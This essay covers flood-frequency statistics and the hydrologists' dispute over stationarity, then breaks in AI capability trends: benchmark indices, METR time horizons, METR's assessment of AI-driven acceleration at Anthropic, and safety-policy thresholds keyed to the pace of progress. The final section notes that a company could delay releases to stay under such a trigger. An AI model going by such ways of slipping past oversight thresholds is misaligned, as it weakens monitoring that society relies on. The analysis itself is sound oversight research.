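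## Flood risk and the dispute over stationarity

An engineer designing a levee has to choose its height, and so has to decide whether past floods are still a good guide to future ones. Hydrologists have argued about this since 2008, because a warming climate changes the rain, snow and evaporation that determine how high rivers rise.

### From yearly floods to a design flood

An engineer takes the highest flow in each year of a river's record, fits a probability distribution to these annual maximums, and finds the flow that the river has a 1 percent chance of exceeding in any one year. This flow is called the "100-year flood", and 100 years is its return period. Despite the name, such floods can come less than a century apart. If the odds stay the same and the years are independent, a house at the level this flood reaches has a 26 percent chance of flooding at least once in 30 years.

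*What is a 1,000-year storm and why does it matter?* (Costello, 2026) corrects the same misunderstanding about rain. A return period for rain applies to one place and one duration, so storms that are very rare at any one place happen somewhere in a large country every year. According to AccuWeather, Colorado State University counted 35 points in the United States where 24-hour rainfall exceeded the 1,000-year amount in a single year. A country with 35,000 independent locations would average 35 such points a year in an unchanging climate.

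Few river records are much longer than 100 years, so the engineer has to extrapolate. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, recommends a small family of distributions for this. With the simplest, the Gumbel distribution, the chance that a year's highest flow stays below *x* is

exp(−exp(−(*x* − *u*)/*a*)),

where *u* is the location parameter, which moves the whole distribution up or down, and *a* sets its spread. The 100-year flood is *u* + 4.6*a*.

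For example, a river where *u* is 1,000 cubic meters per second and *a* is 300 has a 100-year flood of 2,380, and a town might build a levee to hold exactly that flow. The table shows what happens if the location parameter *u* rises while the spread *a* stays the same.

| Location parameter | Yearly chance of exceeding 2,380 | Return period of that flow | New 100-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 100 years | 2,380 |
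| 1,100 | 1.4% | 72 years | 2,480 |
| 1,200 | 1.9% | 52 years | 2,580 |
| 1,300 | 2.7% | 37 years | 2,680 |

A rise of 200 in the location parameter makes the 100-year flood only 8 percent larger, but it nearly doubles the yearly chance that the river will overtop the levee. If the parameter drifts up by 4 a year, it takes 50 years to rise that far. The chance of at least one flood above the levee in those 50 years is 51 percent, compared with 39 percent if nothing changes. Because the size of the "100-year flood" changes every year under a drift, the chance of failure over the life of a structure is a more useful figure.

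### The physical argument

In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that water managers should stop assuming that nature fluctuates "within an unchanging envelope of variability". Planners were relying on that assumption for water infrastructure that cost more than half a trillion dollars a year worldwide, much of it meant to last for decades.

The argument rests on physics, not on a trend in flood records. Air can hold about 7 percent more water vapor for each degree Celsius of warming, so the heaviest rain can become heavier. Warming also turns some snow into rain, shrinks the snowpack that feeds spring floods, and increases evaporation, so soils are drier and can absorb more water. Changes in atmospheric circulation move rain from one region to another. Some of these effects enlarge floods and others reduce them, so physics is a strong reason to think the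 odds are changing but a much weaker basis for predicting the change at a particular river.

The projections in the 2008 paper were also of average runoff rather than floods. Its map, as described in AZoCleantech's *Water Management in the 21st Century*, compares the average yearly volume of river runoff that models project for 2041–2060 with that of 1900–1970. That volume matters for reservoirs and irrigation, but a river's average flow and its floods can change in opposite directions.

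### Slow swings that look like trends

Rivers tend to have long runs of wet years and of dry years. The British hydrologist Harold Hurst documented this in the middle of the twentieth century, while working out how large a reservoir the Nile would need. With such long-term persistence, a river's flow can stay above its average for decades and then return to it, so an analyst with 50 years of data may mistake part of a slow swing for a trend or a break.

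In 2005 Tim Cohn and Harry Lins of the US Geological Survey (USGS) showed in "Nature's Style: Naturally Trendy" that trend tests greatly overstate the significance of a trend if they ignore this persistence. A calculation with the Hurst exponent, *H*, illustrates the problem. *H* is 0.5 when there is no persistence and approaches 1 as persistence gets stronger. If a single year's flow has a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* years has a standard deviation of

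σ × *n*^(*H* − 1).

When *H* is 0.5, averaging 100 years cuts the noise to a tenth. When *H* is 0.8, it cuts the noise only to four-tenths, about as much as averaging six independent years would. Suppose an analyst compares the first 50 years of such a record with the last 50, using a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate for independent years. The analyst will find a change in about 38 percent of records, even though the process never changed.

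Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) accept in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'* that rejecting stationarity from observations alone can be "exceedingly difficult" if such persistence is possible, but they worry more about missing a real trend. In the example river, the drift of 4 a year would nearly double the danger in 50 years. Even if the years were independent, a standard test on a 50-year record would have only about a 27 percent chance of detecting that drift, and persistence makes detection harder. When there is a physical reason to expect a change, failing to detect one is weak evidence that the odds have stayed the same.

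### When a constant model does better

The Italian hydrologist Alberto Montanari and his Greek colleague Demetris Koutsoyiannis have made the most sustained case for keeping stationarity. In *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) say there is "no doubt" about climate change, but they object to the models that engineers would use in response.

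Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) argue in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards* that to build a model whose probabilities change over time, an engineer needs a rule that gives the probabilities for every future date. Data on how much of a river basin is paved could supply such a rule, because pavement sends rain into the river faster. If nobody can predict the change, they treat it as one more source of uncertainty and recommend a constant distribution wide enough to include it.

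They also point out that a changing model has more parameters to estimate, which makes its estimates more variable. The model still reduces bias if the change is real and the engineer describes it well. If the engineer relies on a poor projection, both the bias and the variance can get worse, and the town pays for a levee that is too high or too low.

For the example river, even with no drift and the right distribution, 50 years of data narrow the 100-year flood only to between about 2,100 and 2,660 (a 90 percent interval). A drift estimated from the same data has a standard error of about 2.9 a year. If the engineer wants the 100-year flood for a date *h* years after the middle of the record, ignoring the drift makes the estimate wrong by roughly *h* times the true drift, while estimating it adds an error of typically *h* times 2.9. The constant model is therefore more accurate on average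 unless the true drift is larger than about 2.9 a year. The drift of 4 is above this threshold, but a drift of 2 is below it, although in 50 years it would raise the levee's yearly chance of failure from 1.0 to 1.4 percent.

Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby reached a similar conclusion in their 2015 paper "Stationarity Is Undead". They reanalyzed three American rivers that other researchers had used to illustrate changing models, and added confidence intervals to the estimates. The uncertainty was so large that the changing models offered little practical improvement. Serinaldi and Kilsby also pointed out that an engineer who fits a trend must assume it will continue for the life of the structure. If a city grew quickly for 40 years and then stopped, floods downstream may have risen fairly steadily during that time, but extending that trend would give the wrong answer. They recommended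 keeping the constant model and reporting its uncertainty, unless the engineer can identify a mechanism behind the change.

These objections are strong against fitting a trend to a single gauge, but Milly and colleagues never proposed that. In their reply, they say that estimates of change should combine climate theory, models, flow data and expert opinion. They also agree that any model needs a random part whose probabilities stay fixed, and they write a river's flow as *a* + *bz*, where *z* is that random part and *a* and *b* can change over time (this *a* is not the Gumbel spread). Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, instead recommend adjusting old observations to represent future conditions, for example by allowing for urban growth, and then fitting a constant model to the adjusted data. The two procedures can give much the same answer, so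 the dispute is partly about terminology.

The rest of the dispute is about whether to trust a projection of the direction of change. Lins and Cohn (2011) and Koutsoyiannis and Montanari suggested that engineers could keep a stationary model and allow for greater uncertainty. Milly and colleagues answered that using a wider distribution for the future than for the past is itself a departure from stationarity. They are right, but widening the distribution has different consequences for the levee than shifting it.

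Suppose one engineer trusts a projection that the location parameter will rise by 200, while another thinks a rise and a fall of 200 are equally likely. The first engineer's estimate of the 100-year flood becomes 2,580. The second's becomes about 2,440, which is above the old estimate because a rise would add more danger than a fall would remove. So even an engineer who has no idea which way floods will change should build somewhat higher than the old record implies. Whether to build for the other 140 depends on how reliable the climate models are, and Milly and colleagues themselves call the models, and their links to hydrology, "uncertain and insufficiently tested".

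### What the measurements show

The longest American records gave little evidence that floods were rising everywhere. In 2012 Robert Hirsch, a co-author of both papers by Milly and colleagues, and Karen Ryberg examined 200 US gauges with 85 to 127 years of data, on rivers with few dams and little urban development. They tested whether annual floods changed with the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They found no strong evidence of increasing floods in any of the four regions they defined. In the Southwest, floods became smaller as carbon dioxide rose, and the relationship was statistically significant. Their method allowed for floods that strike neighboring gauges together and for persistence in flood size lasting up to a few decades.

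This is good evidence against a large, uniform increase in American floods up to that time, but weaker evidence against small increases, or against local increases offset by decreases elsewhere in the same region.

Flood trends in Europe are also mixed. In 2019, Günter Blöschl and colleagues reported on data from thousands of European gauges between 1960 and 2010. Floods grew in northwestern Europe, where autumns and winters had become wetter. They shrank on medium and large rivers in southern Europe, where there was less rain and more evaporation, and in eastern Europe, where there was less snow to melt. Regional trends ranged from an increase of about 11 percent per decade to a decrease of about 23 percent, so an average for the whole continent would have hidden most of the variation.

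Fifty years is short enough that natural persistence could explain some of these trends. The flood trends match regional changes in rain, soil moisture and snow, which makes the case for a changing climate stronger than any single gauge could. The match helps explain why the floods changed, but the cause of the regional changes is less certain because a slow natural swing could have produced some of them.

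Dongmei Feng found in a study of the world's rivers that flooding is becoming more common in their upstream sections, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Cincinnati sees record rainfall in weekend deluge* (2026). Brown University's *Study* (2026) describes an analysis of hourly rainfall at 80 airports in New England from 1980 to 2020. Total summer rain stayed about the same, but long, light rains decreased and short, heavy downpours increased substantially. As with the break in variance in the town's outages, a test on total rainfall alone would have missed the change.

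The New England study measured rain, and heavier rain does not always mean larger floods. A short downpour can overwhelm a city's drains within an hour. On a large river, the same storm may matter less than how wet the soil already was or how much snow was melting.

A single storm is poor evidence of a trend. On July 17, 2026, a storm in Cincinnati dropped about six inches of rain and broke records going back to 1948. It also exceeded the 100-year standard that engineers use there, according to the University of Cincinnati. But even in an unchanging climate, a gauge has a 54 percent chance of recording at least one 100-year storm in 78 years.

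### What engineers did

Official American practice for rivers stayed close to the position of Montanari and Koutsoyiannis. Under Bulletin 17C, the federal guidelines for estimating flood frequency published in 2018, engineers fit a log-Pearson type III distribution to annual floods, using historical accounts and geological traces of earlier floods where they exist. The procedure assumes stationarity, meaning that the odds do not change over time. Engineers may let the parameters vary if there is enough scientific evidence to measure the effect of a changing climate, but they have to justify and document the method.

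Other countries add a margin. England's Environment Agency publishes percentages for planners to add to peak river flows, and these percentages vary by river catchment and by how far ahead the planner is looking. Bavaria has added 15 percent to its 100-year design floods since 2004. For each degree of warming, Australian guidance from 2024 adds 8 percent to design rainfall for storms lasting a day or longer and 15 percent for those lasting an hour or less.

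With a margin like Bavaria's, the levee in the example would hold 2,737 instead of 2,380. That would still be enough if the location parameter rose by 200. If the parameter never rose, the levee would protect against roughly a 330-year flood, and the town would have overspent but come to no harm. A fixed margin also spares engineers from estimating a trend at every gauge. But one percentage for a whole region can be wrong for individual rivers, as the opposite trends within Europe suggest.

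For rainfall, American engineers rely on estimates from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The current edition, Atlas 14, assumes that the odds of heavy rain don't change over time. NOAA has published it in regional volumes since 2004. The volume that covers Ohio dates from that year, according to NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026), so engineers in Cincinnati still work from estimates more than 20 years old. Many structures follow even older rules. Planetizen's *El Niño takes lives, infrastructure as U.S. storm systems prove ill-prepared* (2026) cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the country's more than six million culverts (the pipes that carry streams under roads) are in states with outdated design standards.

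Rainfall estimates can change a great deal even when analysts assume constant odds. WeatherNation's *NOAA Updates Rain Amounts to Qualify as 100 or 1000 Year Flood* (2018) reported that NOAA had raised its estimates for parts of Texas, with the 100-year, 24-hour rainfall around Houston rising from 13 inches to 18. The revision does not show how much the climate changed, because NOAA also used more data, including the rain from Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

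Losing one of the largest values in a rainfall record can also noticeably change the estimated odds of extreme rain. An observer in Murfreesboro, North Carolina, recorded 11.10 inches for September 16, 1999, during Hurricane Floyd, but the archive listed 1.10 until NOAA staff checked the handwritten form. They now search old reports for other missing extremes.

Atlas 15, which NOAA is developing to replace Atlas 14, will be the first national edition to assume that the odds of extreme rain change over time. NOAA says the first of its two volumes will estimate present odds, allowing for trends in past observations, and the second will multiply those estimates by factors from climate models to project future odds. In the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Good news for engineers* (2025), geologist Dan Walker described Atlas 15 as a transition from relying entirely on historical observations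 to including what is likely to happen next.

NOAA released a pilot for Montana in September 2024, but the national edition has been delayed. The agency first planned to release preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states in 2025, then in early 2026. In May 2026, it expected to release them by September. In late August, NOAA (2026) was still using Atlas 14 to map how rare a Midwestern storm had been.

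The future of the second volume is less certain. In 2025 the Daily Herald reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had ordered a review of it, and that work on the projections had been on hold for months. The Association of State Floodplain Managers (ASFPM) reported in *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* that the pause in contracts lasted about a month and that NOAA had confirmed it would go ahead with both volumes. But Smith (2025), of NOAA, said in slides about the project that "at this time" the full release would have one volume, with present-day estimates only. NOAA nevertheless asks reviewers of the preliminary estimates, in a form, which levels of warming from 1.5°C to 5°C they would use from the second volume.

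With only the first volume, an engineer would know how the odds of heavy rain had changed up to now, but would have to guess the odds for the rest of a culvert's life. Some regions have other projections. For Florida, the USGS's *Development of Projected Depth-Duration-Frequency Curves* (2026) gives design rainfall for two future periods, ending in 2059 and 2089.

### Why hydrologists could look beyond frequencies

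Hydrologists dealt with changing flood odds long before they argued about the climate. Dams, drained farmland and growing cities all alter floods, and engineers know roughly how. They can calculate the effect of a new dam from its size and the rules for releasing water, then check the method against past flows or data from other rivers that already have dams. This lets them replace the old flood frequency without waiting for a century of new floods.

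Hydrologists cannot run the same checks on a warming climate. Milly and colleagues point out that there are no other globes to experiment on, and that greenhouse gases have never risen this fast in the geological record. They think no one has found a successor to stationarity, and they call finding one a major challenge. Hydrologists know much more about why floods are changing than about how large the changes will be.

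Hydrologists can detect a change sooner, however, by pooling records from many rivers. At a single place, it takes about 900 years to detect a doubling in the rate of a once-a-century flood. With 100 gauges that had independent floods and whose old 100-year levels were known exactly, it would take about nine. Real floods often strike many gauges together, so 500 gauges might contain only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the test would take about 18 years. The pooled rivers must also respond in the same way, and physical knowledge helps hydrologists choose them. Combining snow-fed rivers in eastern Europe with rain-fed ones in the northwest would cancel out much of the change they want to measure. A catastrophe that affects the whole world has only one record, so a forecast of it has to rely more heavily on a causal model, if a good one exists.

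New observations can also show that a model is wrong. If a model predicts larger winter floods in one region and smaller snowmelt floods in another, gauges in both will test it within a few decades, and engineers can revise their design values before most of the structures wear out. This depends on keeping the gauges running, which is why the 2008 paper called for continued observations as well as better models. The paper said that models can help synthesize observations but never replace them, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management*.

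## Breaks in AI capability and compute series

AI developers release new models every few weeks, and researchers score them on dozens of tests, so analysts have far more data for finding a break in AI capability than in the rate of disasters. The data show fairly clearly that progress sped up in 2024. They also suggest a later speed-up at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, though people disagree about its cause.

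### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Each benchmark is useful for telling models apart for only a few years, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 percent, so no single benchmark covers a long enough period to show whether the pace of progress has changed.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one capability index, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their equation is

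score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the scores at once. Old and new models can share a scale even if no test suits both, because models in between took some of the same tests as each.

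The zero point and the units are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 2.65. The equation predicts a WinoGrande score of 83 percent for GPT-4 and 93 percent for GPT-5. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, it predicts 23 percent and 88 percent. The research organization Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different scale, where GPT-5 scores about 150.

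A single number can't measure everything a model does. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The newest benchmarks are also the hardest to place on the scale because few models have done well on them yet, so the index is least certain at its recent end, where break tests already have the least power.

### The break in 2024

To look for a break, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines, meeting at an unknown date, to the models that set a new capability record at release. The best-fitting date was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 a year before it and 0.689 a year afterward, or 1.95 times as fast. They had decided to count only a ratio above 2 as an acceleration, so the ratio in the real data fell just short.

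Ho and colleagues also tried the method on simulated data. With a moderate amount of noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the pace never changed, it reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations on average, and in 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, it would be only about 2.6 times as likely to report an acceleration with a doubling as without one. Such a report would raise a 10 percent prior probability of a break to about 23 percent. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, and suggest replacing it with a proper sequential test.

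Another measure showed a similar change. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but possibly every four months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, estimates that they grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. The agreement is useful because METR's tasks differ from most of the benchmarks in the index, but many of the models are the same.

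The usual explanation for the acceleration is reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The estimated date, like that of the break in American GDP, could easily be off by several months. If it is right, something else started the acceleration.

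### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding method. It fitted eight curves to the data up to a given date and checked how well each predicted the next six months, rather than how well it fit the past. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

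| Measure | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes |
| METR time horizon, in logarithms | Yes |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| Index of WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming tasks | No |

For the three measures that accelerated, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast, so the data contain both a break in level and a break in trend. The conclusion held when the analysts changed which models they included, and when they adjusted for more frequent releases in recent years, which can look like faster progress.

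This is better evidence than the fit with a break in April 2024, because a curve that follows noise usually predicts badly. It still doesn't establish the shape of the acceleration, because several other curves that bend upward predicted nearly as well and imply very different futures.

The WeirdML result has two possible explanations. Models taking the test get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. Alternatively, the analysts might have missed a break, because the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

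All three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. For an update in November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

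*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmarks with companies' records of their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons inferred from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap in level does not contradict a break in trend, because dividing every time horizon by 33 would leave the growth rate unchanged. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmarks implied, which is more relevant to whether the trend broke.

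A four-month record is too short to test for a break. An 80 percent standard can also hide progress, because no model will reach it if more than one task in five is impossible due to missing data or vague instructions.

### Is the curve about to flatten?

A series that grows exponentially for years can still level off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released from 2019 to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed, on June 6, 2025.

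They also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. In this model, each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a new one can keep total growth looking exponential. The basic curve had its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. Without another breakthrough, growth would then fade.

Later models have exceeded the ceiling of the single S-curve. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best models could manage tasks of less than two hours in June 2025, so a curve with its inflection point then has a ceiling below four hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on November 24, 2025, five days after the last model in the data, had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the next version, Opus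 4.6, reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's test had few tasks that long, so the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is above the curve's ceiling.

The model with two S-curves allowed fast growth for longer, so it needs a separate test. An S-curve's percentage growth rate falls to half its initial value by the inflection point, so time horizons should have been growing noticeably more slowly by the middle of 2026. But METR reported in its November update that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. That counts against the June 2026 date, though a later slowdown remains possible.

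Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. They were right about the fragility, since their curves fit the existing data well. The single curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. However, they fitted their curve by minimizing errors in the time horizon itself, so the few most recent models had the most influence, while METR fitted its line to logarithms, which gives each doubling equal weight. Unlike Epoch AI's test, both comparisons used only the data the curves were fitted to.

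There is also a plausible reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* argues that developers could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but that once it makes up a large part, this spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The analysis forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

### Computing power

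Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, has also had breaks. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues divided its history into three eras. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with improvements in computer chips. It then doubled about every six months as researchers took up deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The third era began in late 2015, when companies started to train a separate group of models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of the time.

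The estimated growth rate of training compute depends on which models and years the analyst includes. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues included more models and more years and found slower growth. Forecasts extrapolated from OpenAI's figure would soon have been far too high.

The eras are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that compute for leading models was growing four to five times a year, or doubling every five to six months. Ho and colleagues found that leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on the capability index over their whole record, of which about 0.30 came from better algorithms. In their model, capability rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Explaining the other 0.25 would therefore take compute growth of e^(0.25/0.168),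 or about 4.5 times a year, which is similar to Epoch AI's estimate.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 0.168 comes from only three families of models, and their estimated yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency ranged from nothing to fiftyfold. Separating the two sources is still useful. If capability growth speeds up while compute keeps growing at its old rate, the cause is more likely to be better algorithms or data, which AI systems can help produce.

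### METR's study of Anthropic

METR thinks this happened at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the company, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, hiring and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, which use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

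| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

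The 95 percent interval excludes an unchanged pace, but the range of estimates across analyses nearly includes one, so choices about the data matter more here than random noise. The interval is also too narrow if anyone chose October 2025 because the trend seemed to change then, as it would be for any break date found by looking at a chart.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) quotes a passage from the report in which METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

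If growth in compute did not speed up, progress in algorithms had to speed up by more than progress in capability as a whole. Using the figures from Ho and colleagues, doubling the total would require algorithms to contribute about 0.85 units a year instead of 0.30, or nearly three times as much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure and then estimates how much more productive researchers would have to become. If progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of compute for experiments, doubling or tripling it with the same compute requires labor to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

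The agreement between 10 and 12 is modest support at best, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them and the calculation depends on the assumed square roots. If labor mattered less than compute, the required gain would be even larger.

Readers outside Anthropic can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", citing confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Outsiders can examine the 1.9 figure more closely than the rest of the case, while METR's 80 percent is largely a judgment they have to take on trust.

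### One speed-up per company

After METR published its study, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. In this account, the 2024 break occurred almost entirely in OpenAI's models, which pulled ahead of everyone else's and so determined the industry's trend. Anthropic's models showed no change then, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025 and they took the lead.

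On this account, each company sped up once, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning began to produce gains, and the industry's leading edge did not double its pace twice. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because the assistants of 2024 were too weak, so nostalgebraist sees little reason to credit them with a similar one at Anthropic a year later.

The estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this account well. If other companies had already sped up during 2024, their faster pace would be part of the baseline and the later change would look smaller. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also considered two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

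Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, which is a difficulty for nostalgebraist's explanation. The explanation works only if Anthropic didn't start training at a large enough scale until months later, and outsiders don't know when it started. METR's view could also be partly compatible with nostalgebraist's, since reasoning training might have started the acceleration while AI assistance kept it going.

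One year of faster progress at one company fits both explanations, but future data should help to separate them. If each company speeds up only once, Anthropic's pace should stay near its new level or fall back. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the pace should keep rising, and companies that sped up in 2024 should speed up again as their own assistants improve.

### A jump or a steeper slope

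Another possibility is that the pace never changed and Anthropic released one unusually good model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that the result might have been a fluke, that Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index, or that it might have spent far more than usual on training. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can't repeat a fivefold increase in size every few months.

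The difference between a jump and a steeper slope shows up only in later models. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 15 points a year, and on METR's new line it rises by about 29. If Mythos had added eight points at once and the slope had not changed, every later model would stay about eight points above the old line. With the steeper slope, the gap would grow by about 14 points a year.

METR could compare a single jump in capability with a faster pace of progress because it had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) But the internal models' scores kept moving away from the old trend line, which a single jump cannot explain. Including them also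 raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

But a jump and a steeper slope can occur together. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data well. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start affecting research raised this to 1.69. Both figures are below METR's main estimate but inside its interval. Some of the internal scores also appear to come from different versions of the same underlying model, so they provide less evidence than the same number of scores from separate models would. METR's case against a jump alone is convincing, but its case for a full doubling is weaker.

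### Trend breaks as triggers

AI companies have written policies that require stronger safeguards when AI speeds up AI research and that use a change in the rate of progress as a warning sign. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these policies.

| Company | Change in pace that meets the threshold | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Twice the rate expected without significant help from AI | Two years' normal progress in one year |
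| OpenAI (April 2025) | One generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Several months |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Not specified |

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that outsiders could check. If model *n* of a company has an index score of *C*ₙ and a release date of *t*ₙ, the recent rate of progress is

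*r* = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋ₖ) / (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋ₖ),

where *k* is how many record-setting models back the comparison goes. The company crosses the threshold if *r* is at least five times the baseline rate *r*₀ and the two models are at least three months apart. The baseline must come from a fixed period. If it were always the previous year's rate, progress could speed up by half every year without ever triggering the rule, although the pace would be more than seven times the original after five years.

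They worked through the case of Mythos. Anthropic's index gave it 161 points on April 7, 2026. The previous record-setter, Opus 4.6, had come out only 61 days earlier, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 points 134 days earlier. The recent rate was

*r* = (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year.

The baseline is the rise from 122 to 138 points in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, well short of the threshold of 5. Mythos would have needed about 175 points to cross it. Comparing Mythos with Opus 4.6 instead, and ignoring the three-month rule, gives a ratio of 3.29.

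The scores were read off a chart, and a slope through two points is sensitive to small errors. If the gap between Mythos and Opus 4.5 was 14 or 18 points, the ratio would be 2.3 or 3.0. None of these ratios is close to 5, so the conclusion holds, but with a threshold of 2 or 3 the result would often depend on measurement error.

Anterola and colleagues chose a fivefold pace for three months because it produces as much extra progress as Anthropic's doubling for a year. Both put the company 12 months ahead of the old trend, since (5 − 1) × 3 and (2 − 1) × 12 are both 12. But a company that stayed at twice its old pace for years would gain a year on the trend every year and never cross the fivefold threshold. A rule based on accumulated extra progress would detect both kinds of speedup. By that measure, Mythos represented about 7 months of extra progress since Opus 4.5, and METR's later estimate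 of 1.9 times the old pace over a year comes to nearly 11 months.

The rule's design also means it detects acceleration late, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. A new model's score reflects research done before that model could help, so the pace may already have risen further by the time anyone measures it. They also point out that a company could delay a release to keep its measured rate down. The rule does not require proof that AI caused the acceleration. They defend this choice partly by arguing that faster progress, whatever its source, gives society less time to prepare for new dangers.

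### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

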